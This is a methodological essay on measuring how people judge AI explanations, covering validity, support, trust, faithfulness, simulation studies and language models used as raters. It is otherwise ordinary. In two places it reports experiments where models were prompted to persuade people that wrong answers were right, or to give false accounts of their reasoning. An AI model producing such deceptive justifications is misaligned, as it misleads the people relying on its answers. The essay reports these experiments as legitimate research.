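Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, applied factor analysis to a survey of 286 people. Participants answered common-sense questions with advice from a virtual agent and saw one of seven kinds of explanation or none. They then rated 30 statements about the explanations, such as "I could easily follow the explanation to arrive at an answer to the question." After statements with low loadings were removed, three factors were enough to account for the answers. The researchers interpreted these factors as transparency, usability and simulatability, which is how well people think they could reproduce the agent's reasoning. The shortened survey has 14 statements, and Cronbach's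 alpha for the three groups of statements was between 0.81 and 0.83.

The evidence for three separate judgements is weaker than it may appear. The researchers wrote or chose the statements to cover those same three qualities, and selected the final 14 using the same answers that produced the factors. They left it to later work to test the short version on new participants. Negative wording can also create factors, as may have happened with the trust scale that Scharowski and colleagues tested.

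Soprano and colleagues used a related method, principal components analysis, which finds the combinations of ratings that vary most across items. Correctness and the speaker's trustworthiness lay close to overall truthfulness, while comprehensibility and precision lay further away. They conclude that the seven dimensions are independent and all needed.

The low agreement makes it doubtful that the dimensions are separate, because random answers would also make them look separate. The researchers note that only 12% of workers gave a statement the same rating on every dimension, but careless workers may vary their answers too. The recorded times also raise doubts. They average 85 seconds for overall truthfulness, which included finding a web page as evidence, and between 3 and 9.4 seconds for each dimension. The times for the dimensions rise steadily in the order of the questions, so they may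 be running totals, which would leave about a second for each dimension. A simple model combining the dimensions also predicted the fact-checkers' verdicts no better than overall truthfulness did.

### Comparing judgements and methods

In 1959 Campbell and Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod comparison, which measures several qualities with several methods and compares all the correlations. For explanations, one method could be a direct yes/no question. In the other, raters could choose the true statement from a pair (for validity) or the label that the explanation justifies (for support). A different group of raters should use each method.

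The invented correlations below show two possible outcomes.

| What the evaluator compares | Separate judgements | Mostly a halo effect |
|---|---|---|
| The same judgement measured by different methods | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Different judgements measured by the same method | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Different judgements measured by different methods | 0.20 | 0.25 |

If validity and support are separate and both methods work, the first row should have the highest correlation, because two measurements of validity should resemble each other more than they resemble measurements of support. In the last column, the answers depend more on the form than on the judgement it is supposed to measure, so an evaluator should not interpret differences between validity and support.

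Comparing yes-or-no answers with choices from a pair requires at least twice as many ratings. It also can't reveal a confusion that affects both methods. For example, raters who think "true" means "relevant" may make the same mistake with either method.

### Changing one property at a time

The most direct way to test whether the ratings are separate is to change one property of an item and see which ratings change. Correlations between ratings depend on which explanations are in the sample, whereas an experiment lets the evaluator vary truth and support independently.

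| Change to the dolphin item | Rating that should change | Ratings that should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Label from "mammal" to "fish", with the explanation "is intelligent" | Label correctness | Validity, support |
| Explanation from "breathes air through lungs" to "is intelligent", with the label "mammal" | Support | Label correctness, validity |
| Explanation from "lives in the sea and has fins" to "breathes with gills", with the label "fish" | Validity | Label correctness, support |

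Each rater should see only one version. In the last row, gills are a stronger reason than fins for choosing "fish", so a yes/no support question works better than a scale. Trust doesn't appear in the table because any of these changes could reasonably affect it.

Suppose the last change reduces the share of raters who call the statement true from 90% to 20%, and the share who say it supports "fish" from 85% to 75%. Validity has fallen by 70 points and support by 10, though support should not have changed. The ratings are then mostly separate, and the evaluator has an estimate of how much perceived validity affects the support rating. Repeating the test with other items would show whether the estimate holds generally.

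Existing studies contain partial versions of this test. *Minimalistic Explanations* compared explanations of right and wrong labels. Besides the fall in trust, the share of picture fragments that participants recognised dropped from 75.64% to 18.52%, and their difficulty ratings rose from 2.66 to 4.70. But explaining a different label meant showing a different fragment, so these differences cannot be attributed to the label alone.

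Silva and colleagues varied the type of explanation but kept the advice the same. Across all participants, ratings of the explanations correlated with trust at 0.56. The type of explanation affected these ratings, whose means ranged from 145 for tables of probabilities to 177 for counterfactuals. It had no significant effect on trust, whose means stayed between 60.5 and 66.2. The two ratings are therefore probably separate judgements, despite the correlation. However, with only about 36 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate effect on trust.

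*Perceived System Predictability* (2026) found a clearer separation between people's ratings and their performance. The explanation format affected how predictable people thought the system was but had no significant effect on how accurately they predicted it, whereas the noise level did affect their predictions. People who trusted the system more predicted it less accurately, while those who rated it as more predictable did somewhat better.

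Later in their study, Wiegreffe and colleagues changed which explanation people saw by training a program on acceptability ratings and using it to choose among five GPT-3 explanations for each question. The table covers the 156 common-sense questions for which the program rejected GPT-3's default explanation.

| Rating, from −1 to 1 | Default explanation | Explanation chosen by the program |
|---|---|---|
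| New information | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Support for the label | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Acceptability | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Factuality | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Grammar | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Support ratings rose while factuality and grammar ratings fell, which is good evidence that raters weren't just repeating a single general impression. The program changed several properties at once, so the comparison can't show how much one rating affects another.

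A lack of significant differences is weaker evidence that ratings are separate. In a study by Einarsson and colleagues, reviewers flagged at least one source as untrustworthy or irrelevant in 65 of 187 answers based on web searches. Answers with and without flags did not differ significantly in whether they addressed the question, read well, stayed within scope or avoided hallucinations. The researchers conclude that fluency and staying on topic do not indicate whether the sources are sound. But the flagged answers scored lower on all four criteria, including language (73% against 83%) and avoiding hallucinations (84% against 92%). A larger sample might show that these differences are real. To argue that a rating did not change, an evaluator needs a confidence interval narrow enough to rule out a change that would matter.

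### Studies that combine the four questions

No known study has collected all four ratings (label correctness, validity, support and trust) from the same people, so there are no published figures for how all four relate. The closest studies each cover two of them.

| Study | Label correctness | Validity | Support | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Play MNIST For Me!* | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Wiegreffe and colleagues | No, raters assumed that the label was right | Yes | Yes | No |
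| Rajagopal and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes |

In *Play MNIST For Me!*, participants also completed an eight-question satisfaction survey, and in the second experiment they rated how correct the system was overall. Explanations had a small effect on correctness ratings and no detected effect on trust, which suggests that the two judgements are at least partly separate.

A study can ask more questions without getting closer to measuring the four judgements. In *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification* (2024), five laypeople and five researchers rated explanations of image labels for fluency, ease of understanding, persuasiveness, insight and overall quality. Raters found the new system's explanations the most convincing and insightful, but slightly harder to understand than the shorter ones from other systems. None of the five ratings measured whether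 the explanations were true or the labels were right.

Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues had three researchers score a sample of explanations on nine criteria, including whether the image supported every claim. All nine criteria appeared on one screen next to the predicted label, which was green if correct and red if wrong. The researchers therefore did not have to judge whether the label was correct, and its colour could influence every score.

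## Interpreting ratings that diverge

When raters answer "yes" to one question about an item and "no" to another, the combination can show what is wrong with the item, but some combinations are just rater mistakes. If raters independently make errors on 10% of their answers to each of the three questions about label, truth and support, about 27% of the ratings of a flawless item will contain at least one mistaken "no". An evaluator should therefore count a pattern only when most of an item's raters show it, and check that it is more common than on the control items.

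| Pattern | Dolphin example | What it suggests | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| True but unsupporting | "Mammal" because it "is intelligent" | A general remark, a bad reason honestly reported, or a link that raters don't know about | Change the feature in the input and see whether the label changes; ask an expert about the link |
| Supporting but false | "Fish" because it "breathes with gills" | A text generator that invents facts to fit the label | Ask for an explanation of the other label for the same photograph |
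| True and supporting, wrong label | "Fish" because it "lives in the sea and has fins" | One-sided evidence, or a misleading input | Show the evidence against the label too |
| All three good, low trust | "Mammal" because it "breathes air through lungs" | Errors on other items, high stakes, or an off-putting style | Compare trust before and after the rater has seen errors; ask for reasons |
| High trust, weak explanation | "Mammal" because it "is intelligent" | A label that is obviously right, or fluent writing | Look at trust in wrong labels; show a better explanation beside the weak one |

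### When truth and support diverge

A true statement that doesn't support the label is often a general remark about the animal. "There is a boat in the background" would get the same ratings, but it may be the most useful explanation in the sample if the classifier really does rely on boats. Evaluators can test this by editing the boat out of the photograph and running the classifier again. If the label changes from "mammal" to "fish", the classifier needs fixing rather than the explanation. Training the text generator to write more relevant sentences would hide the problem.

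Sometimes raters see no support because they lack background knowledge. "Has a horizontal tail fin" is a good reason to call a sea animal a mammal, because the tail fins of fish are vertical, but many people don't know this. If experts accept the link and lay raters reject it, the explanation can keep the same fact but needs a sentence explaining how it supports the label.

A false statement that would support the label suggests that the generator worked backwards from the label. To test this, the evaluator can give the generator the same photograph with the other label. If it mentions gills when the label is "fish" and lungs when the label is "mammal", it is basing its claims on the label, not the animal. A false claim about the picture, such as "the skin has scales", may have a different cause, since the classifier could have mistaken light on wet skin for scales.

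A false explanation is easiest to overlook when the label is right. Suppose a user reads that a dolphin is a "mammal, because it has thick fur". The label is correct, so the user makes no wrong decision and accuracy figures don't reveal the error, but the user now believes something false about dolphins.

### Good explanations of wrong labels

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, asked people to check a language model's answers to questions about short passages. One question was which title Genghis Khan received after his death. The model answered "founder of the Yuan dynasty", and the explanation highlighted the words "posthumously declared", among others. According to the passage, he was posthumously declared the dynasty's founder, so the highlighted words are true and a fair reason for the answer. The answer is still wrong, because the title he received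 was "Khagan".

In one study, 136 participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, with highlighted words, a written explanation or no explanation. They accepted 515 of 544 right answers and 261 of 544 wrong ones, even though they could read the passage themselves. Their ratings of an explanation's quality and helpfulness depended more on whether the answer was right than on the type of explanation. A low helpfulness rating may therefore mean only that the rater noticed that the answer was wrong.

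People who trusted the model more judged the answers less accurately (a correlation of −0.38), as did those who found the explanations more helpful (−0.26). People found the highlights from integrated gradients, a method that scores each word's influence on the answer, least helpful. Yet those who saw them judged 81% of answers correctly, compared with 72% for those who saw human-made highlights and 79% for those who saw none, though these differences were not statistically significant. Pafla and colleagues suspect that an unhelpful explanation makes people read the passage more carefully.

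The negative correlations should be interpreted cautiously. Participants accepted nearly every right answer, so their scores depended mostly on how many wrong ones they rejected. Anyone who noticed many errors had good reason to report low trust at the end, so low trust may have been a result of good performance rather than its cause. With a model that is right 95% of the time, a suspicious user could easily do worse than a trusting one.

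A language model can also produce this pattern on request. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) use "adversarial helpfulness" to describe explanations that make a wrong answer look right. They took 500 common-sense questions, chose the second-best answer to each, and told models to convince an audience that it was definitely correct. Three online workers rated how convincing each answer was, choosing 1, 3 or 5, before and after reading the explanation. With GPT-4's explanations, the mean rose from 2.96 to 3.53. The workers rated the same explanations 4.68 out of 5 for factual correctness, so checking the facts would not have revealed a problem.

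The effect was much smaller for the other two models in the human test, 0.06 points for Claude and 0.10 for GPT-3.5. Ratings collected before the workers had read anything written by a model also varied between the three models, from 2.96 to 3.74. That gap is larger than any of the effects and probably reflects differences between groups of workers. The test was also a worst case, because the models were instructed not to admit that other answers were possible. The results show that models can easily produce true-sounding arguments for wrong answers, but they don't measure how often models do so unprompted.

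In one of the examples, GPT-4 gave a factually sound defence of a wrong label. The first sentence describes two young boys in shorts and sandals throwing pebbles from a dirt path into water. The second says that two boys are throwing pebbles into water, which clearly follows. GPT-4 argued for "neutral" (neither follows nor contradicts) because the second sentence leaves out the clothes and the path. It does leave them out, but a sentence can follow from another without repeating every detail. Ajwani and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to look for persuasive techniques in the explanations. It found this kind of reframing in more than 90% of the explanations for such sentence pairs, and selective evidence in 67% to 79% of the common-sense explanations, depending on the model.

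An evaluator who finds many true and supporting explanations of wrong labels should therefore look at what those explanations leave out. For a dolphin labelled "fish", the explanation "lives in the sea and has fins" leaves out the lungs. To find out how much the omission matters, the evaluator can give another group of raters an argument against the label. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 human judgements of how plausible answers to common-sense questions were. Arguments for an answer raised its average rating and arguments against it lowered the rating, even though people need little help with such questions. If raters' opinion of "fish" depends mainly on which argument they see, their approval is weak evidence that the label is correct.

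### Arguments for and against the same answer

The 2026 experiment by Palod and colleagues included explanations that argue both sides. They recruited high-school graduates to judge answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problems. Each judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, and earned a 25-cent bonus for every correct judgement.

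Five groups of 25 people saw different things:

- the answer only
- the answer and the reasoning trace, which is the text that the model wrote before answering
- the answer and a summary of the trace
- the answer and a one-sided explanation, which argued that it was right
- the answer and a two-sided explanation, which argued both for and against it

Other models wrote the summaries and explanations. The last two columns below come from applying the same sensitivity and bias formulas as before to the acceptance rates.

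| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

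Palod and colleagues draw a sharper contrast than their figures support. They conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are persuasive but not informative, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. But traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and didn't change acceptance of wrong ones, so they have the highest sensitivity in the table. Summaries raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, an effect the researchers credit to two-sided explanations alone.

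They also say traces and one-sided explanations increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But this share was lower in all four groups that saw explanations (40.9% to 43.9%) than in the group that saw only the answer (47.3%). For participants who said they could not solve a problem at all, traces did slightly better than two-sided explanations on both accuracy (58.9% against 56.7%) and false trust (43.9% against 45.9%).

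All of these rankings are uncertain. Each acceptance rate rests on about 100 judgements, so a difference between two rates has a margin of error of about 13 points, or more if one person's judgements resemble each other. The drop from 54.2% to 46.9% in acceptance of wrong answers is well within that margin. The largest gap in sensitivity, about 0.4, is also smaller than its margin of about 0.5. Only the rise in acceptance of right answers with traces and one-sided explanations exceeds the margin of error, and only slightly.

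Two-sided explanations still look promising because people who saw them were no more inclined to accept answers in general than people who saw only the answer. A larger experiment is needed to test whether this holds.

The same participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer.

| Explanation | Rated helpful | If helpful: answers judged correct | If helpful: accuracy | If unhelpful: answers judged correct | If unhelpful: accuracy |
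|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided explanation | 83.0% | 69.3% | 59.6% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 72.4% | 59.7% | 64.0% | 50.9% | 50.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.0% | 77.3% | 57.0% | 25.0% | 58.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 56.5% | 86.7% | 55.8% | 35.6% | 66.7% |

People who found a trace helpful were more likely to accept the answer, whether it was right or wrong, and judged answers less accurately than people who found the trace unhelpful. Based on rates calculated from the published figures, people accepted about 89% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones when they found the trace helpful, compared with about 53% and 22% when they found it unhelpful.

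This doesn't prove that traces rated helpful mislead people. Participants rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so those who had accepted it had a reason to rate its trace highly. People who rated a trace unhelpful may also have been better judges to begin with. By contrast, people who found one-sided and two-sided explanations helpful were more accurate. A helpfulness rating should therefore never replace a judgement of the label, but a high rating is not a warning sign by itself.

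*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, a 2026 user study, similarly found that persuasive explanations increased reliance on an AI's predictions without a meaningful benefit to accuracy. People who saw only the predictions already followed right ones more often than wrong ones, and more of them outperformed the AI than in the groups with persuasive explanations.

### When trust does not follow the other ratings

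Raters may give a good item a low trust rating because of errors they saw in other items. If an evaluator fills half the sample with wrong labels, raters are likely to distrust the classifier even on the items where it did well. Comparing trust ratings from before and after each rater saw an obvious error for the first time will show how much of the distrust comes from the sample. If the classifier is right far more often in ordinary use, its users will probably trust it more than the raters did.

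The style of an explanation can also affect trust. In the study by Pafla and colleagues, people rated ChatGPT's explanations about as good and as helpful as sentences taken from the passage, but trusted the AI less when they saw ChatGPT's. The researchers suggest that the longer explanations took more effort to understand or seemed to leave more room for deception. Each group had only about 15 people, so the result needs repeating. The simplest next step is to ask raters what would make them willing to use the label without checking it, because their reasons are hard to guess. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 99 people in which some participants gave the lack of an explanation as a reason to trust a response and others gave it as a reason not to.

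The same experiment shows how a weak explanation can receive high trust ratings. Participants imagined they were reporters choosing a headline with an AI's help, and rated responses in eleven styles. For two of the styles, the researchers had told the model to give a false account of its reasoning. When people rated the responses one at a time, average trust was close to 4 out of 5 and did not differ significantly between styles. When they compared the responses side by side, they ranked the false accounts lower.

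Ranking explanations side by side shows whether people can notice a weakness, while rating each one separately shows whether they notice it without a comparison. Most users see only one response, so separate ratings are closer to ordinary use. An evaluator who finds high trust in a weak explanation can add a ranking to find out why. If raters rank the weak explanation last, they trusted it earlier because they had nothing to compare it with. If they still rank it first, they may not recognise the weakness.

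High trust in a weak explanation is also reasonable when the rater can see that the label is right. Someone who recognises a dolphin may accept the label "mammal" and ignore the remark about intelligence. The evaluator can check whether this explains the trust by looking only at wrong labels. In a master's thesis, *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, Aziz (2026) had eight people rate explanations for 100 hate-speech classifications. Their trust in wrong classifications was 96% to 98% of their trust in right ones. Knowing that the label was right cannot explain this, although people often disagree about what counts as hate speech, and some raters may have thought that the "wrong" labels were right.

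### What no pattern of ratings reveals

None of these patterns shows whether an explanation is faithful, because raters cannot see what happened inside the classifier. The helpfulness question in the experiment by Palod and colleagues is a good illustration. It asked whether the explanation helped people understand how the AI had reached its answer. The highest score went to the one-sided explanations, which a different model had written afterwards to defend the answer. Traces, the only texts that DeepSeek R1 had produced on the way to its answer, came last. (They may not be faithful either, as the researchers point out.)

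Asking raters about faithfulness directly doesn't solve the problem. Aziz's participants rated the faithfulness of each explanation from 1 to 5, and their ratings had almost no correlation (below 0.03) with the thesis's measure of true faithfulness. But that measure was how well the explanation matched the words that other people had marked as hateful. A model may use quite different words to reach its label, so this is a measure of plausibility. The thesis reports that raters did not recognise faithful explanations, but its results show only that they did not recognise explanations that agreed with human annotators. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their experiment, which assumes without testing that the model's ordinary accounts of its reasoning are accurate.

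Researchers usually test faithfulness without raters, by changing the input. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) asked four language models to label texts and pick out the words behind each label. They measured plausibility by comparing these words with words that people had marked, and faithfulness by changing the words and observing how much they mattered to the model's decision. The models picked some words that mattered, which is evidence against dismissing such explanations altogether. But the test covered only correct labels, so it doesn't show whether the models are as faithful when they explain their mistakes.

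Plausibility and faithfulness can even move in opposite directions. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own label for it would change. An edit is faithful if the label really does change. Larger models made more faithful edits. Prompting models to work from a stated rationale led to smaller edits that were closer to what people would have chosen, but these edits changed the label less often. Human raters would probably have preferred them even though they were less faithful.

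No single test settles whether an explanation is faithful. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that different measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so the choice of measure partly determines which one ranks higher. An evaluator who reports faithfulness should name the test and preferably use more than one.

In their position paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (July 2026) argue that the usual tests of explanations suit language models badly. A common test deletes the words that an explanation mentions and checks whether the label changes. But a language model may keep the same label even after every emotional word is deleted from a review, because it relies on what it learned in training. It may also change its label because of a missing comma, or when it is run again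 on the same text, so a changed label is weak evidence that the deleted words mattered. Repeating each test and including harmless edits for comparison would address some of these problems.

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that people assess a model's explanation as an argument, not as a report on the model's reasoning. This suits the questions about validity and support, since people can judge an argument without knowing where it came from. But the researchers also say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which is hard to reconcile with their proposal. Whether faithfulness matters depends on how the explanation is used. Someone who only needs to classify this dolphin can check whether it has lungs and ignore the classifier, but a developer who wants to know how the classifier will label the next thousand photographs needs a faithful account of its reasoning.

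### Forward simulation

For that developer, the natural test is whether the explanation helps someone predict the classifier's output. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's answer, whether or not that answer is right. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input with its label and explanation, then predicts the label for a changed version of that input. *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes* (2022) describes simulation as one of the few tests with people that measure how well an explanation helps them understand a model, rather than how much they like the explanation. The gain from explanations is the accuracy of people's predictions with them minus the accuracy without them.

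The dolphin example shows why the choice of inputs matters. Suppose the classifier labels a photograph "mammal" whenever it detects a boat. One group has read that it relies on signs of lungs, and the other has read that it relies on boats. Both groups then predict its labels for four new photographs.

| New photograph | Classifier's label | Likely prediction after reading about lungs | Likely prediction after reading about boats |
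|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin beside a boat | Mammal | Mammal | Mammal |
| Shark in open water | Fish | Fish | Fish |
| Dolphin in open water | Fish | Mammal | Fish |
| Shark beside a boat | Mammal | Fish | Mammal |

With only the first two photographs, both explanations would score 100%. The other two show the fault in the explanation that raters would have preferred. An evaluation therefore needs inputs on which the classifier departs from common sense. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) used 20 beer reviews and 20 news articles. Each classifier was right on 80% to 90% of the texts chosen, so each set contained only two to four errors. Usefully, though, participants labelled the texts themselves before seeing any explanation, which shows when a "prediction" merely repeats their own opinion.

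Explanations that restate the label are also a problem when participants must predict labels, because they reveal the answer. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) criticises earlier studies for this and avoids it in its own design. According to the summary in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants studied 16 examples with explanations, then predicted the labels of new examples without explanations. For text classification, none of the five explanation methods clearly improved their predictions.

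The 2026 experiment by Baer and colleagues connects forward simulation with faithfulness and ratings. A simulated AI sorted charts into two classes by whether one short stretch of the line held a peak or a valley. Coloured highlights covering 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of that stretch showed participants where to look but not which class to choose. Because the data were artificial, the faithful explanation was known exactly and participants could not rely on subject knowledge. They made 20 predictions with feedback on the AI's actual answers, then 20 without.

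People correctly predicted 69.0%, 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% of the AI's answers, in order from the most faithful highlights to the least. Guessing would give 50%. The share who agreed that they understood how the AI worked fell proportionally much less than people's advantage over guessing. It was 59% with fully faithful highlights, and still 40% and 37% in the two groups with the least faithful highlights.

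Average ratings fell as faithfulness fell, so they were somewhat informative for the group as a whole. But these participants had received feedback on 20 of the AI's decisions, which ordinary raters don't get. Ratings were much less informative about individuals. Answers to five questions about the explanations correlated strongly with each other (0.65 to 0.83), which suggests that they reflected one general impression. They correlated with prediction accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43 when the highlights were fully faithful, but mostly near zero otherwise, when an evaluator would want to use ratings to detect faulty explanations.

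*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) found a similar gap when people had to work out an artificial agent's goal. People rated two kinds of explanation as similarly easy to understand, but were about 20 percentage points more accurate with one than with the other.

Language models' explanations of their own answers have had mixed results. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 people a yes/no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict its answer to an altered version of the question. Seeing GPT-4's explanation raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Hong and Roth count this as an improvement, but it is too small to be sure of, and confidence rose far more than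 accuracy did.

Participants' written comments help explain the result. Explanations were useful when they stated a rule that also applied to the altered question. Convincing explanations could mislead participants when they left out what would decide the model's next answer. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, took this to mean the model would call police officers' work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

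*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is more optimistic. It defines a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs, and reports that language models' explanations do this. Some of this newer work uses language models to make the predictions because studies with people are slow. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the predicting models can do this without relying on the explanation, so an improvement in their predictions doesn't guarantee an improvement in people's.

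A high human score does not prove faithfulness or full understanding. Baer and colleagues showed 51 people fully faithful highlights, and 23 of them predicted at least 80% of the AI's answers. When asked what pattern the AI used, 12 of those 23 named it, nine named a wrong one and two reported none. Some may have learned the rule but been unable to describe it, while others may have learned a trick that worked for these charts. A low score is also ambiguous. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the coloured highlights, not the line underneath, so they may have failed because they misunderstood the format.

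An evaluator can add forward simulation to a rating study at modest cost by recruiting a separate group to predict the classifier's labels, so that this task doesn't influence the ratings. Half of this group would study labelled examples with explanations, and half would study the same examples without them. Both halves would then predict the classifier's labels for new inputs, including several that it gets wrong. If the raters score the explanations highly but the half that saw them predicts no better than the other half, the explanations may still be good arguments for the labels, but they have not helped people learn how the classifier behaves.

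## Using language models as raters

Human ratings are slow to collect and each one costs money, so many evaluators now ask a language model instead. For *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners, and those in industry said they almost always default to automated judges for open-ended text.

An evaluator may want a model to establish a fact, such as whether dolphins have lungs, or to predict how people would answer. A model that knows more than the human raters could get the fact right but predict their answers poorly.

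### Earlier scores based on wording

Before language models could follow rating instructions, researchers often scored an explanation by its similarity to a human-written one. BLEU counts the words and phrases that the two texts share, and BLEURT is trained to imitate human ratings of text. In *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?*, Schuff, Yang and colleagues (2021) compared such scores with human judgements. They recruited 290 online workers to rate labels and explanations from seven systems and from the dataset itself. The workers judged whether the label and explanation were correct, and whether the explanation was grammatical and included the necessary common-sense knowledge.

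The systems' BLEU scores ranged from 18.8 to 29.0, yet the highest- and lowest-scoring systems did not differ significantly on any of the four human ratings. BLEU measures shared wording, which is a poor guide to quality because a good explanation can use different words. In one pair of sentences, one describes happy people passing a street performer and the other describes angry people glaring at him. One system explained the label "contradiction" with "Happy people are not angry people." That is a fair reason, but the dataset's own explanation was a long sentence about an accordion and a mime act.

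The human ratings were noisy too. Schuff and colleagues discarded 31% of the responses because the workers had finished in under five minutes, and the human-written explanations ranked in the lower half on all four ratings. The study therefore doesn't prove that the systems were equally good, but a ten-point lead in BLEU didn't guarantee a difference raters would notice.

### Giving a model the raters' instructions

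To use a language model as a rater, the evaluator gives it the instructions written for human raters, one item to rate and the permitted answers. A program then extracts the model's answers, and the evaluator compares them with human answers to the same items.

Brassard and colleagues tested language models as raters on ACORN, a dataset of 3,500 explanations, each rated by five people on eight criteria. They tried short prompts, votes over several differently worded prompts, and a word-for-word copy of the human guidelines. Copying the guidelines and asking all eight questions at once usually worked best. They chose this method because its answers correlated best with the human ratings, so the results may look slightly better than they should.

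The table gives the results for GPT-4o, the best of the four main models. The first two columns show Krippendorff's alpha for the five people and for the group after GPT-4o replaced one of them at random. The last column shows the rank correlation between GPT-4o's answers and the human majority.

| Criterion | Alpha, people only | Alpha, with GPT-4o | Correlation with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
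| Contrasts the answers | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Supports which answer | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Overall quality | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Related | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| New information | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Factual | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Well written | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Unnecessary information | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

The correlations average 0.72. The paper gives the best model's range as 0.54 to 0.93, but in its detailed results both extremes belong to another model, Mixtral. Either range is so wide that someone relying on the average would trust GPT-4o too little to judge support and far too much to spot unnecessary information. The comparison therefore has to be made separately for each question.

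Even on a single question, a model can agree closely with human raters without being able to detect false explanations. The majority rated so few ACORN explanations false that a model that never answered "no" could still match the majority rating on up to 96% of them. The factuality correlation of 0.69 may come more from recognising explanations that contain no facts than from detecting false ones.

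The alphas show that GPT-4o agreed with the group about as well as a person did, which is easier than matching the group's majority. Brassard and colleagues also tested models as extra raters. The majority ratings of two people plus a model correlated at 0.83 with those of all five people, compared with 0.89 for three people. Adding a model to three people made the result slightly worse.

That test favours people, because the third person's ratings were also part of the five-person majority used as the standard, and the model's were not. A fairer test would compare both with a separate group of raters. The four models are also old now, as they all date from 2024. The researchers advised using models for development and filtering, and people for the final evaluation.

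### One score or several

Newer automatic evaluations differ in whether they keep these questions separate. *CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for classifiers that explain an image's label with a weighted list of concepts. Three people judged each of 900 pairs of explanations, each pair for a single image, and picked the more useful explanation or called a tie. Five small models that can read images then scored each explanation from 1 to 9, and the researchers added the five scores.

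When people preferred one explanation, the summed scores ranked the same one higher 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random ordering. This rose to 83.3% for images on which all three people agreed. With human ties included, agreement was 56.9%, compared with 34.9% by chance. The researchers chose this combination of models and scales from 21 they tried, using the same human ratings, so the results may be a little lower on new images. The summed scores may also have done better than single models partly because sums of five scores rarely tie, and a tie counts as a miss when people had a preference.

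The larger problem is that a single score covers several criteria. The instructions tell each model to consider whether the concepts are relevant, varied and faithfully weighted, and whether they justify the predicted label. A score of 5 for a dolphin labelled "fish" could mean that the concepts support the label but repeat each other, or that they describe the animal well but don't favour "fish". The "faithfulness" criterion only covers whether the weights look plausible. The benchmark therefore ranks explanation methods by their general appeal.

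Hossain and colleagues instead display three separate scores for explanations of answers about images, each from 0 to 1:

- Visual fidelity turns the explanation's claims about the picture into questions and records how many a model confirms by looking. This is close to validity, judged against the picture.
- Contrastiveness hides the answers wherever they appear in the explanation and calculates how strongly the remaining text favours the predicted answer over the others. This is close to support.
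- Concept attribution records how many of the picture's relevant features the explanation mentions.

In one example, a model wrongly answered that two solutions had the same concentration of green particles. Its explanation scored 0.50 for concept attribution, 0.75 for visual fidelity and 1.00 for contrastiveness. The contrastiveness score may be correct, since an explanation can fully support a wrong answer, but it would mislead anyone who took it as a sign of overall quality.

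In other examples, the scores themselves fail. One explanation justified the answer that a shirt was white, and after the program hid the colour words, little evidence was left to judge. Another concerned whether a cow and a sheep were competing or helping each other. It scored 1.00 for concept attribution just for mentioning both animals, and 0.33 for visual fidelity partly because a photograph can't confirm general claims about how animals behave.

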